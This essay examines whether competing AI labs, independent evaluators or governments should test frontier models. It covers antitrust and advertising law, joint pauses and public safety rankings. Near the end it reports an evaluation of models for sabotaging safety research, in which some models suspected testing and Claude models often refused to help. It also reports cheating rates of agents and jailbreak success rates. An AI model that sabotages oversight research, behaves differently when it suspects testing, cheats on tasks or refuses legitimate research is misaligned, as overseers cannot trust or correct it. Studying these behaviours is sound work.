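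The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthropic may have wanted a draft that could pass a Republican Congress. It may also have wanted to make the government go to court next time, after losing Fable 5 for 18 days because of a letter. A large developer might also like a mild federal rule that it can easily meet and that protects it from stricter state rules. That motive would be self-interested, but the rule would lower costs for OpenAI and Google as well.

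### Evidence of intent and cost

The boiler case ended in a verdict because a Senate hearing and a company's own correspondence revealed what its executives had been doing. No comparable document has come out of an AI company. The strongest evidence of strategic intent is therefore selective use of the facts. For example, OpenAI cited Cisco's test without mentioning GPT-4o's result, though that omission might have been careless.

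The Chinese labs that American companies warned about also show little sign of damage. NIST judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June 2026, and about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from six months earlier. Kimi K3 was even better at cyberattacks. Chip controls may well have slowed these companies. Clark cited reports that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. But the United States had imposed the main controls by October 2023, more than a year before Anthropic tested R1, so that test can't have caused them.

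## What does competition law allow?

A company in the United States can usually publish a true finding about a competitor's product, even if it only wants to take that competitor's customers. Antitrust law rarely applies to one company criticizing another unless the critic has a monopoly or is close to getting one. Agreements between competitors get the closest antitrust scrutiny. False claims about products fall under a different law, the Lanham Act.

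### Publishing a critical test

The Lanham Act lets a developer sue a competitor that makes a false or misleading factual claim about the developer's product in its advertising. The developer must show that the claim would matter to buyers and that it lost sales or reputation as a result. It doesn't have to prove that the competitor lied, so the competitor can be liable for an honest mistake.

If a lab advertises that tests prove its claim, a competitor can win by showing that the tests are too unreliable to prove it. For example, if a lab attacked its own model much less than a competitor's and then advertised its model as harder to jailbreak, the competitor could challenge the comparison without showing that the two models are equally safe.

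Courts are more lenient with research papers. In 2013 a federal appeals court rejected a suit over a journal article that compared two drugs for premature babies with breathing problems. The maker of one drug had sponsored the research, and the maker of the other said the article left out important data. The court held that false-advertising law doesn't cover a paper's conclusions on a disputed scientific question if the data are honest and the methods are accurately described. Courts would probably treat the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published on each other's models in 2025 similarly. A chart in a launch announcement looks much more like advertising, even if it contains the same numbers.

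A true claim can also mislead. When OpenAI cited Cisco's test of DeepSeek to the White House, it left out the poor result of its own model, GPT-4o. If OpenAI had done this on a sales page, DeepSeek might have had a case under the Lanham Act, provided it could show that the omission misled buyers. But a submission to the government isn't advertising, so the Act doesn't apply.

European Union law is stricter about comparisons. An advertiser may compare its product with a competitor's only on features that others can verify, and may not denigrate the competitor. A lab that kept its test questions about biological weapons secret could find the verification requirement hard to meet. Dominant companies can also break EU competition law by spreading misleading safety claims. In 2024 the European Commission fined the drug company Teva €462.6 million, partly for misleading doctors and health authorities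 about the safety of a competing multiple sclerosis drug that regulators had approved. American antitrust courts tend to assume that false advertising does little harm to competition, because the competitor can answer it.

### Terms that forbid testing

A closed developer can also try to stop competitors from testing its model at all. Anthropic's ban on using Claude to build a competing product doesn't clearly rule out a safety test. Oracle went further after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published benchmark results in the early 1980s that made its database look slow. It began forbidding customers to publish benchmarks without its permission, and other database companies copied the restriction.

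A lab that breaks such a term can lose its account and face a suit for breach of contract. The developer may struggle to win much money, because its losses would come from buyers learning something true. Courts haven't settled how far they will enforce these bans. In 2003 a New York court stopped Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, from telling customers that they couldn't publish reviews without its consent. But the court objected to wording that misled customers about their rights, so other bans may survive. In 2016 Congress voided standard contract terms that stop individuals from reviewing products, but a competing AI company probably can't rely on that law.

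These terms are therefore better at preventing future tests than at suppressing finished ones. The developer can close the tester's account, and a tester that opens new accounts to evade the block may also break computer-access laws. A developer can't block testing this way once it has released a model's weights. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license, which allows almost any use, including testing by competitors. Competitors can therefore test open-weight models without the developer's cooperation more easily than closed ones, whether or not the open-weight models are more dangerous.

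EU law lets anyone who lawfully uses a copy of a computer program study and test how it works, even if a contract forbids it. This right probably doesn't help much with closed models, because customers send questions to the developer's computers and never receive a copy.

### Lobbying on the strength of a test

Petitioning immunity, which comes from two Supreme Court cases, gives companies wide freedom to take a finding about a competitor to the government. In the first case, in 1961, railroads campaigned against the trucking industry and helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. Their publicity firm made some of the material look as if it came from independent groups. The Court disapproved of the deception but held that the campaign didn't violate the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law.

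The second case, from 1965, involved the coal industry allegations that Oliver Williamson later studied. Large producers and the miners' union had lobbied the labor secretary for a higher minimum wage at companies that sold coal to a federal agency. The Court said such lobbying was lawful even if its purpose was to eliminate competition. Officials need information from the people a rule affects, and nearly all of those people have an interest in the outcome.

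The exception is a sham petition, which a company uses to hurt a competitor through the process itself, regardless of how the government decides. In 1993 the Supreme Court set out a two-part test for whether a lawsuit is a sham. The suit must be so weak that no reasonable person could expect to win it, and the company must have brought it to interfere with a competitor's business through the litigation itself. A court considers motive only if the suit is that weak. In the 1993 case, movie studios had sued a hotel for renting videodiscs to its guests. They lost that suit but kept their immunity because they'd had a reasonable argument.

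Amazon's report on Fable 5 would be very hard to call a sham under this test. The jailbreak worked, and officials had reason to want to know about it, even if they overreacted. If a petition succeeds, the government's decision usually causes the damage, and the petitioner isn't liable for that decision under antitrust law. The sham exception is easier to use against repeated petitions, because courts can look at the whole series. But when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued ViroPharma over its 43 submissions about Vancocin, the courts dismissed the case because the conduct had ended years earlier.

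A company can lose its antitrust immunity if it gives false evidence to an agency or court that is deciding a case on the facts. Courts are more tolerant of false claims in political debates, where officials expect exaggeration. The immunity covers only attempts to influence government, so it didn't protect Allied Tube, which had packed a private association's meeting with its supporters.

The EU allows ordinary lobbying too, but a dominant company that misleads officials faces more legal risk there. In 2012 the EU's highest court upheld a finding that AstraZeneca had abused its dominant position by giving patent offices misleading information to extend protection for its ulcer drug Losec. The Commission didn't have to prove that AstraZeneca had acted in bad faith.

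### Suing a competitor

Because a lawsuit is also a petition, a company can sue a competitor, lose and still be immune from antitrust liability. In *Misuse of the Antitrust Laws*, Snyder and Kauper (1991) studied how competitors used antitrust suits. They examined 74 cases in which the plaintiff had sued a competitor, taken from a sample of 1,935 private suits filed in five federal court districts between 1973 and 1983. The project that collected the data had classed all 74 as complaints about price fixing or dividing up markets.

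That was odd, because when competitors fix prices, a company can usually benefit by raising its own price or undercutting them. Only four of the suits turned out to be about such agreements. In half of the 74, the company alleged that a competitor had excluded it, for example through contracts that blocked access to supplies or stores, or by pricing below cost. Snyder and Kauper found that most of these claims didn't appear to meet even the minimum conditions for harming competition, such as a concentrated market that newcomers would find hard to enter.

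Competitors also did worse in court than other plaintiffs with similar complaints:

| Outcome | Suits by competitors (67) | Suits by others (183) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dismissed or withdrawn | 37% | 21% |
| Ended by a pretrial stipulation | 27% | 40% |
| Settled | 9% | 24% |
| Decided by the court | 27% | 15% |

Judges ruled for the defendant without a trial in another ten of the competitors' suits. Together with the dismissals and withdrawals, these made up about half of the 67 suits. Snyder and Kauper judged many claims from limited records, so some of the plaintiffs may have had better cases than it appears. The data are also more than forty years old, and the Supreme Court has since made it easier to dismiss weak antitrust complaints early. But a defendant that wins still has to pay its lawyers, so even a weak suit can raise a competitor's costs.

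A developer could use the same tactic against whoever tested its model. A $3 million legal bill would be trivial for OpenAI but could close a small non-profit evaluator. A California law lets people who speak on public issues get weak state-law claims dismissed quickly and recover their legal fees. It doesn't cover statements a company makes about a competitor's product to promote its own, so an independent evaluator could often escape such a suit more cheaply than a competing lab.

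### Agreeing to test each other

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, including price fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, which means companies can't defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

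Reciprocal testing should usually get the second treatment, because an agreement to run tests leaves each company free to decide what to sell, when and at what price. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that most joint testing and sharing of safety incidents probably wouldn't raise serious antitrust concerns and would probably survive a challenge.

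The risk increases when the companies exchange commercial information. If OpenAI learned from a safety test that Anthropic's next model was three months away and no better than its own, it could postpone a planned price cut. Customers would lose out even if the two companies never discussed prices. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may explain why the 2025 exchange covered only public models. Both companies also had trade secrets to protect, which would be enough to explain that limit.

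Labs can get some protection from the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 to encourage joint research and later extended to production. Under the act, courts must apply the rule of reason to contracts to carry out qualifying joint work, including experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. If the labs notify the Justice Department and the FTC, anyone who wins an antitrust suit over the work can recover only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. The labs may also recover their legal fees if they win.

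The Act's protection excludes exchanges of information about prices, sales or marketing that the research doesn't reasonably require, and agreements that restrict how a partner markets or distributes its products. The Act would therefore probably protect two labs that designed a jailbreak test together, but it wouldn't protect an agreement between them to withhold any model that failed.

AI labs can also ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. The Department may say that it intends to sue, say that it doesn't, or decline to answer. A refusal to answer could leave the labs more worried than before, and even after a favorable answer, the Department can change its mind and customers can sue. Miller, a practicing lawyer, nonetheless argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

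The EU automatically exempts many joint research agreements, but competitors qualify only if their combined market share is 25% or less. The largest labs would probably exceed that in some markets. They would then have to judge for themselves whether their agreement was lawful, and defend that judgment if the Commission disagreed.

### Agreeing that a failed test delays a release

A promise to delay a model after a failed test is much riskier, because the companies are agreeing to limit what they sell. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed such a scheme for frontier models. If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would stop training and deploying it. Other developers would hear about the failure and pause work on similar models. They would also hold back related research while the danger was investigated, and would resume only after meeting agreed safety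 thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme. In Felstead (2026), *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, and in his longer paper, he explains how the antitrust risk changes:

| Version | What makes developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure, with no promises | Low, because each developer decides alone |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | High, and possibly illegal per se |
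| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with the same auditor | Lower, but one developer's failure still stops the others |
| Pausing requirements | A law or regulation | None for obeying it |

The commitments that would make a pause reliable also make it easier to prove an illegal agreement. A lab that pauses alone may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. But if the labs promise to stop together, check that everyone has stopped and punish anyone who cheats, they have documented most of what a plaintiff must prove.

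The scheme would discourage false accusations more than a one-sided delay would. If only the accused developer has to stop, its accuser can take its customers in the meantime. If both have to stop, a false alarm also hurts the accuser, unless it has no similar model in development. But a court might mistake the scheme for a cartel, because when all the leading developers hold back their best models, each has less reason to cut prices or improve the models it already sells.

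Labs may not be able to defend an agreement that restricts competition by saying it was meant to improve safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding. The association said that competing on price would lead to shoddy, dangerous work. The Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks courts might be more sympathetic to AI companies because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't their customers. The scale of the possible harm is the more promising distinction, since a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer.

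EU law also treats agreements to limit output as serious violations, but it lets companies argue that the benefits justify the restriction. They must show that consumers get a fair share of those benefits, that the restriction is necessary and that substantial competition remains. The leading labs would have trouble meeting the last condition if they all agreed to pause.

A US lawsuit has already challenged an alleged agreement among AI companies to slow development. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow AI development and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed agreement the same day, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Six days later, four subscribers sued the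 companies named in that title, arguing that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

The subscribers' complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they had a legal problem. OpenAI had said it wouldn't wait for an exemption, and its policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The subscribers don't claim that the safety concerns are fake or object to the companies asking the government for regulation.

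Executives who publicly support slowing down haven't necessarily agreed with each other to do it. The subscribers would have a stronger case if they could show what each company promised and that it held something back as a result. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to worry when executives even discuss a joint pause.

### The risks of strict and lenient law

Strict antitrust law could deter useful testing, but there is little evidence that it has. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and later negotiated another exchange. Anthropic has said that clearer antitrust rules would help labs work together, but companies that want an exemption have an interest in emphasizing the obstacles. Antitrust law more plausibly deters joint pauses, because they carry a much greater legal risk.

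The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, thinks the companies also want to protect themselves from challengers. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, and that the regulations would be "barriers to entry" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, but he had a point about the combination, because regulation could keep new competitors out while the exemption let the existing ones stop competing with each other.

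Cooperation on safety can also become an agreement to do less. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler, which avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. At technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust, the three carmakers had agreed not to compete on cleaning it better than the law required. AI labs could similarly agree that a common set of tests is enough and that none of them will run harder ones.

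Labs that certify each other might become lenient without agreeing to. If Anthropic failed OpenAI's model in March, OpenAI could fail Anthropic's in May, so each might learn to go easy on the other. They would have less reason to go easy on a newcomer that couldn't test them in return. In a 1961 Supreme Court case, the maker of a gas burner complained that the American Gas Association, whose members included its competitors, had refused to approve the burner after arbitrary tests, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The Court allowed the suit to proceed. Cloud companies could shut out a new AI developer in a similar way if they refused to host any model without the big labs' approval.

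Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for AI companies, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned of a long history of companies "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in February 2026 they began asking the public what new ones should say.

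New guidelines could reassure labs that want to exchange safety tests, but a safe harbor based only on market share wouldn't help the largest ones. ICLE, a law and economics research center, proposed safe harbors for competitors with a combined market share of up to 20%, or 25% for joint research. Felstead had already pointed out that the limits in the old guidelines would probably exclude frontier labs. Guidelines also wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, so they couldn't have prevented the subscribers' suit.

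## Should rivals, independent evaluators or governments do the testing?

Competition law leaves AI labs fairly free to test each other's models, but it doesn't settle whether they should be the ones to do it. Elon Musk has argued since July 2026 that competitors should examine every leading model before the public can use it. Other industry leaders have called for outside evaluators, a new standards body or no coordination at all.

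### Musk's proposal

In an interview that *The Economist* published on July 23, Musk proposed that the leading companies hold a call about safety every few weeks and give each other a week or two with every new model. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that Musk doubted officials could judge whether a model was ready, but thought competitors could. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Musk wanted to start "immediately" and thought six months was a long time to wait.

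He gave more detail on September 14, speaking by video to the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. According to International Business Times' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026), he wanted xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" Chinese companies to take part. "You would at least have competitors grading your homework," he said. They would check whether a model deliberately deceived people or helped them build biological or nuclear weapons.

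A developer would let its competitors use the new model through its programming interface before release. If they found a problem and the developer didn't fix it, they could publicly call the release unsafe. The warning would not block the release, but Musk expected the developer to hold back because ignoring it would expose the developer to enormous legal liability, according to the Chinese report *想要AI更安全 先让对手来“挑刺”* (东方财富网, 2026).

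A dated warning makes negligence easier to prove, but the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the disasters people fear most. A company worth $200 billion that causes $1 trillion in damage can lose at most $200 billion, so liability for the other $800 billion doesn't deter it. A Chinese developer with few assets in the United States would also have little to lose in an American lawsuit.

It is unclear who would hold the tests. *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a shared "test harness", a common set of evaluations, while International Business Times took the plan to mean that each company would run its own. A developer that has a copy of the tests can train its model to pass them. If competitors keep their tests private, the developer can't do this, but outsiders can't easily check a competitor's claim that the model failed.

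Musk argued that several companies testing the same model would be more likely to catch a problem. They would also be more likely to raise a false alarm. Suppose seven competitors test each model, and each has a 20% chance of spotting a given dangerous flaw and a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a safe model. If their results are independent, at least one will spot the flaw 79% of the time, but at least one will also flag a safe model 30% of the time. If one model in ten has such a flaw, about three quarters of the flagged models will be safe. In practice the companies' tests overlap, which would lower both the 79% and the 30%. But a competitor that wanted to find fault could easily flag safe models more than 5% of the time.

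The scheme would also take a lot of work. If a lab's competitors launch 30 models a year between them and each review takes two weeks, the lab has 60 weeks of reviewing to do every year. A large lab could manage that by moving people from other safety work, but a start-up probably couldn't.

Musk said the scheme would work only if it included China, and suggested an agreement with the Chinese government. Including China makes sense for safety because several leading Chinese developers release open-weight models. They can't recall these models, so a review before release matters more than it does for closed models. But American labs would have to show unreleased models to Chinese competitors while Anthropic is asking for a crackdown on distillation. The US government would probably object too. In June it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to a model already on sale. *Musk calls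 for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts thought a sweeping AI deal was unlikely when Donald Trump met Xi Jinping the following week.

### xAI's interest and safety record

xAI, which is now part of Musk's company SpaceX, would see the unreleased models of seven or eight competitors and show them only its own. Every participant would get the same bargain, but a company that is behind would learn the most from it.

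Musk also has a personal quarrel with OpenAI, one of the companies he wants to review. He lost a lawsuit against it in May 2026, according to the title of Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt implied that Musk worried more about safety whenever somebody else was in charge, Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports. Savitt's job was to make Musk look bad, so his suggestion is weak evidence alone. But Musk also attacked OpenAI's chief executive in the same October podcast conversation in which he repeated his proposal, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'* (2026).

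At the September summit, Musk also mocked OpenAI and Anthropic for warning of a 10% chance of destroying humanity while asking investors how many shares they wanted. 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) notes that Anthropic hoped to raise up to $100 billion. SpaceX competes with both companies for investors' money.

xAI's own record doesn't make it an obvious choice as a safety inspector. Fortune (2025) reported that it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the safety report that leading labs usually publish. It published one about six weeks later. xAI also doesn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members already share information about threats, much as Musk wants companies to do on his regular calls. Axios' *AI leaders versus Elon Musk* (2026) describes his approach to AI as pushing "past guardrails others won't touch", and reports that other AI leaders see it as a threat.

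On the other hand, the scheme would also apply to Grok, and a company with a weak safety record should expect more flags than most. In May 2026 xAI agreed to let the US government's testers examine its models, which is some evidence that Musk is sincere. But a flag would probably do less damage to xAI than to Anthropic, which markets itself as the careful company.

### What the other labs wanted instead

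Amodei published his own plan two days before Musk spoke at the summit. He wanted frontier labs to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Huamani reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this. Musk reposted Amodei's essay with the words "Dario is right". According to 澎湃新闻, Musk later said he agreed about the danger but not with the whole plan.

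Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected a coordinated slowdown and said each company should make sure its own technology was safe. He thought "significant liability" already gave companies a reason to do so. If he is right, a developer should want to find its own flaws before they hurt anyone, and Musk's scheme adds less than it seems to. But even a highly motivated developer can miss a flaw, which is the best argument for outside testing.

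Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, liked the idea of embedded evaluators but said the effort "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities". That is also a fair objection to a scheme in which eight or nine companies would review each other. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, shared the goal of developing advanced AI safely. In his own essay, he criticized treating models, particularly Anthropic's Claude, like people because he thought this made AI more dangerous.

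### The agreement that fell through

The Information reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had privately come close to a binding agreement to test each other's models. It said the plan predated the series of cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's technology.

The agreement was much narrower than Musk's proposal, since it involved only two companies and left out unreleased models. Its ban on keeping the other company's data would have made distillation harder, but it could also have made disputes harder to settle. If OpenAI deleted Claude's answers after a test and Anthropic then said the grader had misread them, OpenAI couldn't use the answers to defend the grading.

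The reason the talks failed isn't publicly known, so we can learn little from the failure about whether competitors are willing to test each other or whether the law stops them.

### What each kind of tester does well

Competing labs, independent evaluators and government institutes have different strengths:

| | Competing labs | Independent evaluators | Government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Build similar models themselves | Vary widely, and labs can outbid them for staff | Vary by country, and can use classified knowledge |
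| Access | Depends on the developer, unless the model is public | Depends on the developer, unless the model is public | Mostly voluntary, though a law could require it |
| Speed | A week or two in Musk's plan | Often only days with a model before release | Can act within days, but may act on thin evidence |
| Secrecy | Whatever they learn goes straight to a competitor | May carry know-how between clients | No product to sell, but may share findings with other agencies |
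| Interest | Gain if the model looks dangerous | May want another contract | May favor national companies |

A competitor's bias matters least when it reports a specific flaw, because the developer can check the report by trying the same attack. A competitor is also likely to be good at finding such flaws, since it has spent years attacking its own models. Its bias matters more when it ranks models, because the choice of attacks and scoring rules can change which model ranks first.

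A claim that a model is safe is even harder to check, because a tester who found nothing may have looked carefully or hardly looked at all. Competitors who go easy on each other are a poor source of such assurances, as are evaluators who depend on the developer for their next job.

### How independent are independent evaluators?

Evaluators who don't sell models often need a developer's permission to test its models, and sometimes its funding. In September 2026, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic is paying Faculty, but said in the announcement that evaluators should not be funded this way. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there are many questions about the field's independence and the state of its science.

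Developers have also tried to control what evaluators publish. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, summarizes what two people with knowledge of the talks told Reuters. In September, Amodei said that companies shouldn't edit evaluators' main findings before publication, and OpenAI took a similar position days later. But according to Reuters' sources, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over publication until at least October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

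Anthropic replied that evaluators it had already worked with chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It kept a right to approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removed confidential details, and evaluators could say so if the cuts were large. Reuters also saw a contract under which some labs already let evaluators publish confidential details without the lab's consent.

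Some control is reasonable, since a report could reveal how a model works or how to get past its filters. OpenAI's version does less harm to readers because they would at least know that something was missing, whereas they might never hear about a report that Anthropic refused to approve. Suppose ten new firms test a model and three of them find serious problems. If the developer blocks those three reports, the public sees only favorable ones, even though the other seven firms reported honestly.

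An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much the payment arrangement can matter. Factories there had to have private auditors measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that these auditors reported only 7% of plants over the legal limit for particulates, when 59% really were. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the economists then assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

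The economists changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. AI evaluators may also care more about their reputations than Gujarat's auditors did. But the result is a good reason to worry when a developer picks and pays its evaluator and can decide not to hire it again.

### What government testers can see

Governments don't need fees from developers, and they can draw on knowledge that private testers usually can't get. For example, much of the information needed to judge a model's advice about nuclear weapons is classified.

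But even governments mostly depend on developers for access to models before release. According to the Center for AI Safety, by May 2026 CAISI, the US government's testing center, had agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements were voluntary, and the executive order then under discussion would not have required testing before release either.

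Britain's AI Security Institute used voluntary access to test whether AI models would sabotage safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). It tested three Anthropic models, including a version of Claude Opus 4.5 that wasn't yet public, and OpenAI's GPT-5. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company and had chances to do its job badly on purpose, for example while working on a project to change its own values. An AI grader flagged some possible sabotage, but every flagged case the researchers checked by hand was a false alarm. However, Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with the research.

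Souly and colleagues also wanted to know how often models suspected they were being tested. The researchers could read the Anthropic models' full reasoning, and with reasoning turned on, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 36% of cases and the early version of Opus 4.5 in 17%. The researchers could not make an equally careful count for GPT-5 because they could not read its full reasoning.

Unequal access to models' reasoning can make the more open company look worse. Suppose two models each suspect a test 20% of the time and say so in their reasoning, but repeat it in their final answers in only a quarter of those cases. A tester who can read the first model's reasoning but only the second's final answers will count 20% for the first and 5% for the second, and may conclude that the second is less suspicious. Developers would then have a reason to share less.

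The study is also evidence against Musk's view that people in government don't understand the technology well enough. The institute's researchers started with Petri, an automated testing tool released by Anthropic, and made its simulations more realistic by studying how Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, communicates with the company's servers. When Sonnet 4.5 compared the institute's simulations with those from the original Petri, it rated the institute's as less like a test 74% of the time. On ordinary programming tasks, the models could barely distinguish the institute's simulations from its employees' real use of Claude Code, but they could still often tell them apart when the tasks offered a chance of sabotage.

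A government with the technical skill to test models may still be biased. When CAISI published its findings on DeepSeek, the commerce secretary used them to promote American AI. Britain has less reason to favor one American company over another, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A government may also have a grievance against a developer at home. The Trump administration had one against Anthropic when it suspended Fable 5. The best reason to involve a government is that it can stop a release, but it could misuse that power, which is the best reason to ask it for evidence.

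### Three public rankings

Buyers who don't want to rely on a lab's view of its competitors can look at public rankings, but these also depend on choices about what to test and how to score it.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reports on 78 models. The security firm writes its own tests and keeps the questions private so that they don't end up in training data. For chemical and biological weapons, it measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will succeed. It also measures how often an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Lower scores are better:

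| Model (November 2026) | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Cheating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Differences across the industry can be larger. Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break models without knowing which ones they are attacking. In November 2026, about 4,500 people made 5.7 million attempts. Among the 24 models Gray Swan ranked, 0.3% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra succeeded, compared with 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If each attempt on a model had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 26% chance of breaking GPT-6.1 Terra and would almost certainly break Nemotron.

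Hiding the models' names removes one kind of bias, because attackers can't try harder to break the models of a company they dislike. But Gray Swan has some ties to the companies it ranks. It ran a prompt-injection test that Anthropic used in the launch of Claude Opus 4.5. In December its tracker added results for a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labeled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so Gray Swan may now be scoring a model it helped make. It publishes a policy on its independence and invites people to report errors.

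Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, launched its Safety Index on December 1. The index combines four public test sets with one of the firm's own that uses common jailbreaking techniques. A model's score averages how often it refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on refusals.

That weight can decide which model wins. Suppose a cautious model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while a more helpful model refuses 85% and answers 95%. If both kinds of request count equally, the helpful model wins by 90 to 82.5. If harmful requests count four times as much as harmless ones, the cautious model wins by 90 to 87.

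Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, including any filters those services apply. It runs open-weight models on its own computers without filters. This gives a fair picture of what a criminal could do with each kind of model. But it is less useful to a bank that wants to buy an open-weight model from a cloud company that adds filters, and it will tend to make open-weight models look worse.

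The index also has commercial supporters. Nvidia and Microsoft, which both make AI models, helped develop the list of risks that Artificial Analysis published with the index, and industry partners identified the harms that concerned them most. Artificial Analysis limited the first version to harms that almost everyone condemns and left out matters of judgment such as bias and manipulation. This gives the partners less room to favor their own products, but it also excludes much of what buyers might worry about.

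The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades companies instead of models. A panel of outside experts considers, among other things, how each company assesses risks and plans for disasters. In July 2025 the panel gave Anthropic the best grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. xAI and Meta got a D, and DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, got an F. The institute is funded by donations, and xAI got its D even though its founder, Elon Musk, had given the institute $10 million in 2015.

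These rankings can disagree without any of them being wrong. A company could have excellent plans for disasters and still sell a model that is easy to jailbreak, or the reverse. The institute's panel and Gray Swan both ranked OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind, but they judged different things more than a year apart, so neither result confirms the other. Gray Swan also supported the list of risks behind the Artificial Analysis index, so agreement between their two rankings would be weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected organizations.

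If buyers start choosing models by their refusal scores, a ranking will also lead developers to train models to refuse the kinds of requests in the tests, whether or not that makes the models safer elsewhere. Keeping the questions private helps, but developers can still infer the general style of a test from their own scores.

### A standards body that the industry pays for

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that would test frontier models before release. According to Webull's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google*, the body would update its tests as models improved and cover risks including hacking, biological threats and deception. Musk called the plan "a thoughtful framework overall", and Nadella called it "an important piece".

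Hassabis modeled the AI body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Huamani reports that Hassabis thought the AI body would probably also need industry money to hire top experts and pay for computing power.

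A central testing body would solve part of the problem with independent evaluators. If all the developers paid into one fund and the body assigned the testers, a tester who found a flaw in Gemini wouldn't lose a contract with Google. Auditors in Gujarat became more honest under a similar arrangement, though their work was randomly rechecked too. The body's staff could also see unreleased models without working for a competitor.

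The companies that pay for the body could end up running it. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, for failing to police Nasdaq dealers. Some of them had been coordinating their price quotes, which made trading more expensive for investors. An AI body could similarly protect its largest members by choosing tests they already pass or setting fees that small developers can't afford. The SEC eventually stepped in, which suggests that a body like this needs a supervisor with real power over it.

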